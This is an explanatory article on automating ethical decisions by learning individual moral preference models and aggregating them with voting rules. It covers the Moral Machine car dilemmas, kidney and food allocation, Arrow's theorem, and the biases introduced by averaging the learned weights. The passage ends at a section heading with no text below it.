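# Combining machine learning with computational social choice to automate ethical decisions

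## What does each of the two fields bring to an ethical decision?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs work out general patterns from examples. Computational social choice is the study of rules and algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It grew out of social choice theory, which *Introduction to computational social choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) describes as the scientific study of how individual preferences combine into a collective choice. Since about 2016, researchers have joined the two fields to automate decisions that raise ethical questions, such as which patient receives a donated kidney, which charity receives a load of surplus food, and what a driverless car does when every possible manoeuvre will hurt somebody. In outline, a computer learns a model of each person's preferences from a few dozen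 answers. When a new case comes up, it uses the models to predict how each person would vote and combines the predicted votes into a decision.

A committee could decide any one of these cases given enough time, but not when cases recur often or need an immediate answer. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that voters would have to take the time to vote, preferably in an informed way, on every new dilemma. A food charity faces the same question with each delivery, and when a car's brakes fail, there is no time to ask anybody.

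Programmers have no agreed formal statement of ethical principles to write into software. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, call this arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, since philosophers have argued over the principles for centuries. Even an agreed rule may be hard to program. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, give the example of "don't kill", which can't be translated directly into machine movements because which movements amount to killing depends on the situation. They add that a fixed set of rules will sometimes give an unacceptable result, or no result at all, in unforeseen circumstances. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore propose aggregating people's opinions on the dilemmas themselves instead of relying on agreed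 principles.

### Why neither field is enough alone

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes how machine learning would be applied to ethical decisions. Researchers first decide which features of a dilemma matter morally. When allocating a kidney, these might include how likely the patient's body is to reject the organ and how urgently the patient needs it. For a self-driving car, they might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. People then judge a set of dilemmas, and a learning algorithm is trained to predict their judgments from the features. It can then make a prediction for any new dilemma that fits the same list of features, including one that nobody has considered.

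The algorithm has no principled way to treat disagreement. Suppose that sixty people out of a hundred would give the kidney to the younger of two patients and forty would give it to the one who has waited longer. A single model trained on all hundred sets of answers still returns one verdict. Fitting the model either overrides the forty or gives their view some influence, and nobody chose how much. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when a language model is trained on feedback from people who really disagree, fitting one model to all of them already aggregates their preferences, by a rule hidden in the training objective.

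Social choice theory starts from the fact that people disagree. A voting rule takes a preference profile, which is all the voters' rankings of the alternatives in one decision, and returns a winner or a collective ranking. Anyone can inspect the rule and argue about it. But the rule needs those rankings, and Greene and colleagues list ways the theory's usual assumptions fit AI settings badly. Elections typically have many voters and few candidates, the candidates have no internal structure, and every voter supplies a complete ranking. In AI settings, the alternatives may outnumber the voters, each alternative is a combination of features, and some preferences are missing or imprecise. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible alternatives. No one will rank them all, and a voting rule can't place an alternative that nobody has ranked.

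Each field can supply what the other lacks. Machine learning provides a preference model, a learned function that predicts how one person would rank alternatives, including ones the person never saw. Each predicted ranking serves as a ballot, and a voting rule from computational social choice combines the ballots into a decision.

### The four steps

Noothigattu and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with four steps.

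1. *Data collection.* Each voter answers a few dozen pairwise comparisons, questions that show two alternatives and ask which is better. The answers are training data, so this is machine learning's business. Whom to ask is a question of franchise, and neither field settles it: in the standard mathematics of voting, the set of voters is simply given.
2. *Learning.* From those answers an algorithm builds one preference model per voter, covering all possible alternatives. Machine learning answers for this step too. Its test is whether the model predicts the voter's choices on comparisons that it has not seen.
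3. *Summarisation.* The designers merge the individual models into a single model that approximates the whole group. This step is optional, and it belongs to both fields at once: it is a computational shortcut, but anyone who merges people's preferences is already aggregating them.
4. *Aggregation.* When a dilemma arises, the system derives the voters' preferences over the alternatives actually available and applies a voting rule. Social choice answers for this step. Noothigattu and colleagues reserve it for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate what to do.

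The third step, which summarizes the individual models, is there for speed. Noothigattu and colleagues built their system for driverless cars from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, and no car can consult 1.3 million models in a split second. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on allocating donated food, had few voters and more time, so they skipped the summary and let the individual models vote on each donation. They call the method virtual democracy, which means automating a decision by predicting people's preferences on it and applying a voting rule to the predictions. They describe it as having three steps, though they acknowledge a fourth in a footnote. Procaccia, a co-author of both papers, also teaches it as data collection, learning and aggregation in the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026).

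Kahng and colleagues' ideal is the result that the real voters would have reached if someone had been able to ask them. A system can miss this ideal because its models mispredict the voters, which is a fault in the learning that better data can fix. Better data won't help if the models predict every voter perfectly but the voting rule still produces a result that many people would call unfair.

### What the choice of voting rule decides

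The last step matters because the voters' rankings alone don't determine what the group wants. For example, five voters might have to choose among three alternatives, such as three charities competing for one delivery. Three voters rank them a, b, c, from best to worst, and the other two rank them b, c, a.

The group prefers a to b by three votes to two, and a to c by the same margin. That makes a the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other one in head-to-head majority votes. Copeland's rule, which ranks alternatives by the number of head-to-head contests they win, also puts a first.

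On each ballot, the Borda count gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. With three alternatives, first place is worth two points, second place one, and last place none.

| Alternative | Points from the three voters (a, b, c) | Points from the two voters (b, c, a) | Borda total | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

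On this count b wins. The ballots are the same and only the rule has changed.

Copeland's rule counts only who wins each pairwise contest, while the Borda count also reflects the margin. Alternative b loses to a by one vote but beats c by five to nothing, and that margin gives b a higher Borda score than a. Three voters rank a first and two rank it last, while nobody ranks b last. Whoever picks the rule therefore decides whether a delivery of food should follow the majority or the compromise, which is itself an ethical question.

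Theorists have disagreed for two centuries about whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner should be elected, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists serious defenders of each. It reproduces an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters in which the Borda winner beats the Condorcet winner by 109 points to 101 but loses to it head to head by 41 votes to 40. Changing the points given for each rank would not put the Condorcet winner first in this example unless a second place earned more than a first.

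Following the majority is not always possible, because there may be no majority winner. Suppose three voters rank three options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The group's preferences form a majority cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Copeland's rule and the Borda count both produce a three-way tie, so something outside the ballots has to break it.

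How often cycles occur depends on how people's preferences are distributed. If every possible combination of voters' rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and alternatives grew, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. They cannot occur among an odd number of voters when the alternatives lie along a single line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. Alternatives with half a dozen ethically relevant features do not obviously fit on such a line.

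### Arrow's theorem and the basic axioms

One might hope that a cleverer rule would escape all these troubles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can, given what he thought a reasonable rule must do. He asked for a method of turning the rankings of two or more people into a collective ranking that would meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters happen to hold.
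- It always yields a complete collective ranking, free of cycles.
- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- The group's order between two alternatives depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more alternatives, no method meets all five conditions. Head-to-head majority voting breaks the second, as the cycle shows. The Borda count breaks the fourth. Suppose that, in the five-voter example, the two voters in the minority change their ranking from b, c, a to b, a, c. They still prefer b to a, and the other three rankings stay the same. Yet a now has 8 points and b has 7, so the winner changes from b to a because two voters ranked c lower.

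Collective decisions are still possible under the theorem, but they require giving up one of its conditions or using information other than rankings, the only input Arrow allowed. The economist Amartya Sen argued for richer inputs, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people. Preference models often assign a number to each alternative, but numbers inferred from choices are not automatically measures of welfare. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

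In computational social choice, an axiom is a property that a voting rule may be required to satisfy. Arrow's third condition is one of four axioms that come up often.

*Anonymity* means that the rule treats all voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. A rule that gives some voters extra weight violates it. *Neutrality* means that the rule treats all alternatives alike, so none has a built-in advantage. Some rules deliberately violate it, such as one that requires more than a bare majority of a jury to convict. *Unanimity* requires that if every voter prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too. All five voters above put b over c, so a collective ranking with c over b would violate it.

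*Monotonicity* means that if some voters move the winning alternative up their rankings and change nothing else, it still wins. The familiar system of a first round followed by a runoff violates this condition. In one example in *Voting Methods*, a candidate wins the runoff by 11 votes to 6. If two voters move that candidate from second place to first, a different opponent reaches the runoff, and the candidate loses by 9 votes to 8.

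The Borda count and Copeland's rule both satisfy all four axioms but gave different results for a and b. The axioms can therefore be used to reject a bad rule, but they don't determine which acceptable rule to use.

### Where the idea came from

Noothigattu and colleagues credit the psychologist Joshua Greene, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and their colleagues with being the first to connect computational social choice to ethical decision making. The main concern of that 2016 position paper, however, was that aggregating preferences alone may lead to outcomes that respect no ethical principle. Greene and colleagues expected humans and machines to make decisions jointly, and they asked whether ethical principles could enter the vote as the preferences of an additional "dummy agent" or needed separate treatment. Other voters can outvote a dummy agent, whereas a strict constraint removes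 an option before anyone votes. They favoured strict constraints for basic ethical laws. The four-step method keeps little of this beyond the proviso that the law comes first, though Noothigattu and colleagues hope to add principles over time and to use the vote only for cases that the principles leave open.

A year later, Conitzer and colleagues at Duke University proposed, almost in passing, letting models vote. They were discussing what to do when people disagree about which moral factors count. They wrote that one could adopt the values of a particular person or group, keep only the values that everybody shares, or let "models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives."

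Conitzer and colleagues also suggested that a machine that learns morality from human beings might be morally better than any individual, because the idiosyncratic moral mistakes of individuals could be "washed out in the aggregate". They were replying to the objection that such a machine can never be better than human beings. Noothigattu and colleagues rely on a similar hope that much of the noise from hasty or ill-informed answers will cancel out once many models are combined.

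The hope has a mathematical precedent in Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each juror independently has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right. Then a majority of jurors is more reliable than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five is right about 68 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But if each juror is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. And if all the jurors take their opinion from the same source, the majority is no more reliable than a single juror.

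The theorem applies to an ethical dilemma only if the dilemma has a correct answer, people tend towards that answer, and their errors are largely independent. None of these conditions can be taken for granted, and the third is the easiest to doubt. Conitzer and colleagues note that two descriptions of the same dilemma can draw consistently different responses from people. If the wording leads most voters into the same error, adding more votes will not correct it. The models add another source of shared error because they all use the same list of features. If that list omits a morally important fact, it is missing for every virtual voter. Voting therefore cancels out errors only to the extent that they are independent, which has to be tested.

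## How does a machine learn one person's moral preferences from a few dozen answers?

A learning algorithm receives each alternative as a list of numbers. Noothigattu and colleagues used 23 numbers for each outcome of a driverless-car dilemma. Twenty are counts of different types of characters, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The other three give the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

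The algorithm represents a voter as a second list, with one weight for each feature. It calculates how much the voter values an alternative by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. This model is called linear because each extra unit of a feature changes the value by the same amount.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds fresh random noise to each value at every comparison. That makes it a random utility model, in which each alternative's value to a person is an average plus noise, and answers are only probable. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the Thurstone–Mosteller version, in which the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of one half. Subtracting one noisy value from another adds the two variances, which gives exactly one and keeps the formula short:

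P(voter chooses X over Z) = Φ(w · (X − Z))

Here w is the voter's list of weights, X and Z are the two lists of features, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a difference in value into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent, and 2 gives 98 percent. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic function in place of Φ, and in practice the two models make very similar predictions.

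Suppose a voter gives a weight of 0.5 to the number of lives saved and 0.8 to whether the people saved were crossing lawfully (1 for yes, 0 for no). Option (3, 0) saves three jaywalkers and is worth 1.5. Option (1, 1) saves one lawful pedestrian and is worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The difference is 0.2, and Φ(0.2) is about 0.58, so the model predicts that this voter will save the jaywalkers about 58 percent of the time. With four jaywalkers, the difference is 0.7 and the prediction rises to 76 percent. The weights also imply that lawful crossing is worth 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 lives to this voter.

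### From answers to weights

The algorithm has to infer the weights from the voter's answers. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make those answers most probable. Suppose the voter picks (3, 0) over (1, 1), and then (1, 1) over (2, 0). Under weights of 0.5 and 0.8, these answers have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.62, so the chance of getting both is 0.36. Under weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.38, and the chance of both is 0.30, so the first set of weights fits the answers better.

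With n answers, the likelihood is a product of n such probabilities. Programs maximise its logarithm, which is a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ log Φ(w · (Xⱼ − Zⱼ))

where Xⱼ is the alternative that the voter chose in comparison j and Zⱼ is the one they turned down. The logarithm of Φ is concave, meaning that its curve only ever bends downwards, and a sum of concave functions is concave too. A concave surface has no false summits, so a program that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak. This is why Noothigattu and colleagues could fit a separate model to each of 1.3 million people.

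When there are only a few answers, the fitted weights can grow without limit. Doubling the weights in the example to 1.0 and 1.6 raises the likelihood from 0.36 to 0.48, and doubling them again raises it further. Because both answers agree with the weights, the best-fitting voter is one with no noise at all. The two answers show only that lawful crossing is worth between one and two lives to this voter. Programmers usually add a penalty on large weights to keep the solution finite. The penalty also determines a point within that range, but it is not evidence about the voter.

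### How many answers are enough?

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They ran each election twice, once with the true weights and once with weights learned from noisy comparisons, and counted how often both produced the same Borda winner.

| Simulated election | 30 answers per voter | 100 answers per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
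| Same, but 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| Same, but 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Same, but 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |

Thirty answers give much better results than picking a winner at random from five options, which would match 20 percent of the time. But matching an election's result is easier than predicting one person's choices, because mistakes in the individual models partly cancel when the votes are added up. This is presumably why doubling the number of voters helped. The simulated voters were also built to follow the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and real voters may not follow it.

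Real visitors to the Moral Machine answered about 14 comparisons each, and the model has 23 weights. Even if every answer gave the exact difference in value between two alternatives, 14 equations in 23 unknowns would leave at least nine independent ways to change the weights without affecting the fit. A visitor who never saw a dilemma involving a pregnant woman has provided no direct information about that weight. As long as none of the 14 comparisons duplicates or combines others, some set of weights will reproduce all 14 answers even if the visitor was tossing a coin, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the model has learned the visitor's preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few for truly accurate models, and contrast this with the food-donation project, where many voters answered as many as 100 comparisons and the models predicted roughly 90 percent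 of choices.

### Learning from other people's answers

One remedy is to use other people's answers as well when modelling each person. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the weights of everyone in a group, such as a country, come from one normal distribution. Its algorithm estimates the group's average weights, the spread around them and each member's own weights together. Someone who has answered few questions gets weights close to the group average, and each further answer moves the estimate towards that person's own view. The distribution also captures which weights tend to go together. A culture that highly values infants probably also values pregnant women, so an answer about one helps estimate the weight given to the other.

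Kim and colleagues tested this on Moral Machine data. They trained models on each respondent's first eight judgments, predicted the remaining five, and varied the size of the group from 4 people to 128. The pooled model became steadily more accurate as the group grew, and it beat a model that treated each person separately. The separate model did not improve with group size because it did not use other people's answers.

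Pooling has a drawback when the predictions serve as ballots, because a ballot mostly reflects the group's average opinion where the voter's own answers are uninformative. A dissenter who answered eight questions may be counted with the majority on every issue those questions didn't cover. If the group average is wrong for many people, their models share the error, so voting can't cancel it.

### Having fewer weights to learn

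Using fewer features also helps a model learn from a few answers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses moral dilemmas written in ordinary language, which a text encoder turns into 4,096 numbers, but each participant made only 20 choices. The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing either option in many dilemmas, then condense those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The preference model then needs only ten weights.

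The experiment on moral dilemmas had 450 participants in three groups. In the group that only made choices, the ten dimensions predicted choices left out of the training 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions did. But random directions are a weak baseline. Ten directions selected only because the descriptions vary most along them also did far better than random ones, so much of the gain probably comes from having a few sensible dimensions, regardless of what they are named.

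The names are useful because people can read and correct them. After each choice, participants in the other two groups saw what the model had inferred about their values. Letting them strike out wrong inferences added another 4.5 points of accuracy, and letting them re-rate each inference on a five-level scale added 2.3. The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. In a parallel experiment on films, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections, even though striking out inferences did not make its predictions more accurate.

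### Choosing the next question

A learner can also get more out of each answer by asking better questions. In the two-feature example, the voter's choice of (3, 0) over (1, 1) showed that lawful crossing is worth less than two lives. Asking next about (5, 0) against (1, 1) would add nothing, because the answer already follows. Asking instead about (2, 0) against (1, 1) would show whether lawful crossing is worth more or less than one life, which halves the remaining range. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is called active learning.

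*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two such methods with random questioning. One asks about the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks all the models that remain plausible and asks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about which is right. The simulated voters weighed 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. Both methods learned faster than random questioning as long as a voter's weights were stable and combined linearly.

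The advantage depends on those conditions. When a simulated voter who weighed five features changed those weights partway through, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions based on answers that no longer held. Experiments would have to show whether real people change their minds in this way.

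The Bayesian method kept its lead when the voter had fixed weights and only the final answer was noisy, but active learning had almost no advantage when the weights themselves varied from question to question. It also helped little when the simulated voters followed if-then rules and the learner assumed a weighted sum. Keswani and colleagues conclude that anyone using active learning on moral questions should first find out how unstable and non-linear the preferences are.

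Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used adaptive questions with real people. Participants compared two sets of results for the whole American transplant system, rather than choosing which patient should get a heart. Six features described each set of results, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. The algorithm keeps all the possible weightings of these features that fit the answers so far, and each new answer rules some out. If too wide a range remains after 30 questions, the algorithm switches to a second procedure that is guaranteed to reach the required precision. In simulations with six features, random questions had not reached the target precision after 250 comparisons.

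The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, and the learned weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers correctly. Leaving out "too close to call" answers raised the figure to 80.0 percent. Most misses were near-ties. Accuracy is 91.2 percent if a prediction also counts as correct when the model puts the rejected option ahead by no more than 0.1. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better than the weights. The sample was small and came from academic communities, and the researchers removed people who gave up early, so the broader public's answers might be harder to predict.

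Zilberstein and colleagues also proved that, for any method of this kind, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of features. Greater precision requires comparatively few extra questions. If six features take about 40 questions, 23 features would take about 150 at the same rate, more than ten times as many as the average Moral Machine visitor answered.

### Are moral preferences really weighted sums?

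Linearity keeps these numbers manageable. Zilberstein and colleagues showed that if we assume only that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome even for two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of features, so a learner with a few dozen answers has to assume some further structure.

Many people do not weigh features the way a linear model does. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with people who were asked to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that allocates kidneys. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features in favour of each patient and chose the patient with more.

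*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) presents a preference model that can represent such habits. The model first learns an editing rule for each feature, which may ignore the feature, apply a threshold or give diminishing returns. It then adds up the edited values and compares the totals, for instance with the Bradley–Terry formula. The linear model is the special case in which every rule multiplies its feature by a fixed weight. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

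Cousins and colleagues tested the two-stage model on kidney decisions by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. It predicted 90 percent of unseen choices in both. Logistic regression, which is linear, scored 90 and 89 percent, while decision trees, which follow if-then rules, scored 83 and 79. The two-stage model's extra flexibility therefore added almost no accuracy over logistic regression, probably because a straight line drawn through a step still puts most pairs in the right order. Each participant answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and each model trained on 70 percent of the answers, or roughly 400, so the scores don't show how well the two-stage model would predict after training on only thirty.

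The two-stage model did give a better account of how people decided. For one participant, it was right 78 percent of the time, against 76 for logistic regression. It also showed that, for this person, having one dependent rather than none mattered far more than having two rather than one, and that years of life gained affected the choice only when a patient had no dependents. A linear model misses both patterns. Given two otherwise identical patients, one with a single dependent and one with four, it would cast this person's vote for the second with high confidence, even though the person sees little difference between them.

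## How can a million people be consulted in a split second?

A car whose brakes have failed has a split second to combine its voters' models into one decision. Noothigattu and colleagues had 1,303,778 models, one for each visitor to the Moral Machine website whose answers they used. They did most of the aggregation in advance, so the car needs to store only a single list of 23 weights.

### The dilemmas and the data

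Researchers had built Moral Machine to study how people judge accidents involving driverless cars. Noothigattu and colleagues realised that the answers could also be used to automate the decisions. A session on the website consists of 13 dilemmas. In each, a car has lost its brakes, and either outcome sacrifices one group of characters to spare another. One dilemma is a choice between pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, and passengers including a male executive, two elderly people and a girl.

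Some dilemmas isolate a single trade-off, such as young against old or men against women, while others fill both groups with random characters. The designers added the head count as a 23rd feature. It is the sum of the character counts, so it adds no new information, but it lets one weight represent the number of lives.

The visitors made 18,254,285 comparisons, an average of little more than one session each. The collection later grew to 39.61 million decisions by 4 million people, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas*. Visitors compared only two outcomes at a time. A model that gives every outcome a value can still rank ten of them, but rankings of more than two are extrapolations.

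### Turning a million models into one

The summary step averages all the voters' weights, feature by feature, long before any accident. In an emergency, the car scores each alternative with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. That takes 23 multiplications per alternative, however many voters there are.

Holding the full vote would be much harder, because ten alternatives have 3,628,800 possible rankings and the Thurstone–Mosteller model has no simple formula for the probability of each one. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a summary that reproduced the average of all voters' ranking probabilities. They had no straightforward way to find the weights that came closest, so they matched the values of the alternatives instead.

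They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. The summary's value for an alternative follows a normal distribution of fixed width, so its divergence from the voters' mean value depends on the summary weights only through this term:

(w̄ · x − w · x)²

Here w̄ is the average of the voters' weights, w is the summary's list of weights and x is the alternative's list of features. The term is zero for every alternative when w equals w̄, so the average is the best single list by this measure.

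But the measure doesn't reflect how far apart the voters are. In the proof, the mean of N voters' noisy values has a variance of 1/(2N), which is almost zero for 1.3 million voters even if they disagree strongly. The summary model then uses a variance of one half, which is the variance of a single voter's noise.

Suppose half the voters value three alternatives p, q and r at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half value them at −3, 0 and 3. All three averages are zero, so the summary model makes every ranking equally likely and puts q first a third of the time. But according to the individual models, almost nobody would put q first. Averaging gives the same result for a society split into two opposing groups as for one in which nobody cares.

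### Why the voting rule stops mattering

After building a summary model, the designers still have to choose a voting rule, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice makes almost no difference. They treat the probability that the summary model assigns to a ranking as the share of voters who hold it. The alternative with the highest average score then wins, or at least ties for first, under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule. These rules include plurality (which counts only first places), the Borda count and Copeland's rule.

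The proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. The theorem also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings and makes the arithmetic easier. In that model each alternative has a strength, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total strength. The same rule then fills second place from the alternatives that remain. If a, b and c have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking a, b, c has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. An electorate of 60 would divide as follows:

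| Ranking with a above b | Voters | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 | b, a, c | 15 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 6 | c, b, a | 4 |

Each number on the left is larger than its partner on the right, so a swap-dominates b. The proof has three steps.

1. *A higher average value gives swap-dominance.* Suppose a has a higher average than b, and the noise produces two values, one high and one low. It is more likely that a drew the high value and b the low one than the reverse. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model the ratio of the two likelihoods is e raised to the power 2 × (difference between the drawn values) × (difference between the averages), which is never less than 1. This holds wherever the other alternatives fall, so every ranking with a above b is at least as likely as its partner.
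2. *A reasonable rule can't elect b and reject a.* Suppose that one did. Take the surplus ballots on the left of the table (5, 5 and 2) and exchange a and b on each of them. Every exchange moves b up and a down, so under a monotonic rule b still wins and a still loses. But the new set of ballots is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule must now elect a and reject b. That is a contradiction.
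3. *One alternative dominates all the others.* The averages are ordinary numbers, so they can't form a cycle. The alternative with the highest average swap-dominates every other one, and by the second step no rule of this kind can leave it out.

In the example, a has 30 first places to b's 20 and c's 10. It also leads the Borda count, with 81 points to b's 64 and c's 35, and wins its head-to-head contests against both.

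None of this requires the voters to agree with each other. Of the five voters from the start of this account, three ranked the alternatives a, b, c and two ranked them b, c, a. Copeland's rule elected a and the Borda count elected b. Neither of these alternatives swap-dominates the other, because three voters hold a, b, c and none holds the swapped ranking b, a, c, while two hold b, c, a and none holds a, c, b.

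Suppose the three voters value a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so b wins on the summary's ballots under every rule that the theorem covers, including Copeland's. Yet when the five individual models vote, noise included, a beats b by 51 percent to 49. Under the summary model, only 42 percent prefer a. If the three voters had valued a at 3 instead of 2, with their rankings unchanged, a would have had the highest average and won under every rule. The averaging therefore determines the winner in a case where Borda and Copeland would otherwise disagree.

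*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the theorem using two weaker relations. Alternative a majority-dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. Alternative a position-dominates b if at least as many voters put a first as put b first, at least as many put a in their top two as put b there, and so on down the ranking. The two relations can order the same pair of alternatives differently. Suppose that of eleven voters, four rank the alternatives a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Then a majority-dominates b by six votes to five, but b position-dominates a because b has more first places and appears in more voters' top two.

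Under random utility models with independent noise from a broad family of distributions, the two relations give the same order. Fioravanti and colleagues show that many voting rules then select the same alternative. These include the Kemeny, Young and Dodgson rules and every scoring rule that gives fewer points for each lower place. When ballots are unrestricted, many of these rules can elect an alternative while rejecting one that beats or ties with it head to head.

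They suggest that a designer could justify a decision by citing the attractive properties of all these rules. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the rules have those properties with respect to the summary's ballots, not necessarily the voters' own. In the five-voter example, a designer who defended b as the majority's choice would be wrong about the five voters.

### What happens when an alternative disappears

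A car may have five possible manoeuvres at one moment and three a moment later. If the best of the five is still available, it would be odd for the car to abandon it because two inferior manoeuvres had become impossible. Noothigattu and colleagues call a system stable if, whenever at least one of the original winners remains, the winners from the smaller set are exactly the original winners that are still in it.

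The Borda count isn't stable in general. In their example, half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Taking one voter from each half gives these totals:

| Alternative | Borda points among all five | Borda points after u and v disappear |
|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 2 |
| y | 5 | 3 |
| u | 4 | – |
| w | 3 | 1 |
| v | 2 | – |

The winner changes from x to y although no voter has changed their mind and x is still available. Both halves rank x above u and v, and x loses the points it earned from beating them. Copeland's rule also switches from x to y.

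With the summary model, both rules become stable, and Fioravanti and colleagues extend this result to many other rules. Each alternative has a fixed score that does not depend on what else is available, so removing u and v does not change the scores of x and y. Stability is useful in a machine that faces many slightly different sets of alternatives. However, if real voters held the rankings in the example, a stable system would have to depart from their Borda result either before or after u and v were removed.

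### Who has the most influence on the average

Scoring an alternative with the average weights gives the average of all the voters' scores for it, so the car is adding up the voters' estimated values. A voter with larger weights contributes larger numbers to the sum.

Suppose a car must choose between saving two jaywalkers and one lawful pedestrian, and voters weigh the two features from the previous section, lives saved and lawful crossing. Two voters each have weights of 0.5 and 0.8, so they value the jaywalkers at 1.0 and the pedestrian at 1.3. A third voter has weights of 3 and 2, and values them at 6 and 5. The average weights are 1.33 and 1.2, which give the jaywalkers 2.67 and the pedestrian 2.53, so one voter has outweighed two. This is compatible with the axiom of anonymity, which requires only that the result stay the same if people exchange their weights and does not guarantee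 everyone an equal say.

The size of a voter's weights reflects how consistently they answer, because the model's noise is fixed, so consistent answers produce large estimated differences in value. A voter who calmly applies one rule every time gets larger weights than one who agonises and wavers, so the larger weights can't be defended on the grounds that people who care more should count for more. Noothigattu and colleagues warn against reading social value into choice probabilities, yet their averaging adds up values inferred from those same probabilities.

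Each voter gives so few answers that the fitted weights can often grow without limit. Their final size then depends on the penalty, or on when the program stops searching, rather than on the voter.

Wang and colleagues address this by capping the sum of the absolute values of each voter's weights before averaging. They did this mainly for privacy, but the cap also limits how far one person can move the result. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), which is mainly about how little influence averaging gives minorities, analyses a version in which all voters' weights, treated as vectors, have the same length. Only the direction of the average affects which alternative wins, so rescaling the average changes nothing. Rescaling the voters' vectors before averaging can change the winner because it can change that direction. In the example above, equal lengths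 would return the decision to the two voters who favoured the lawful pedestrian. The drawback is that someone who clicked at random would then have as much influence as someone who answered carefully.

### How closely the summary matches a vote

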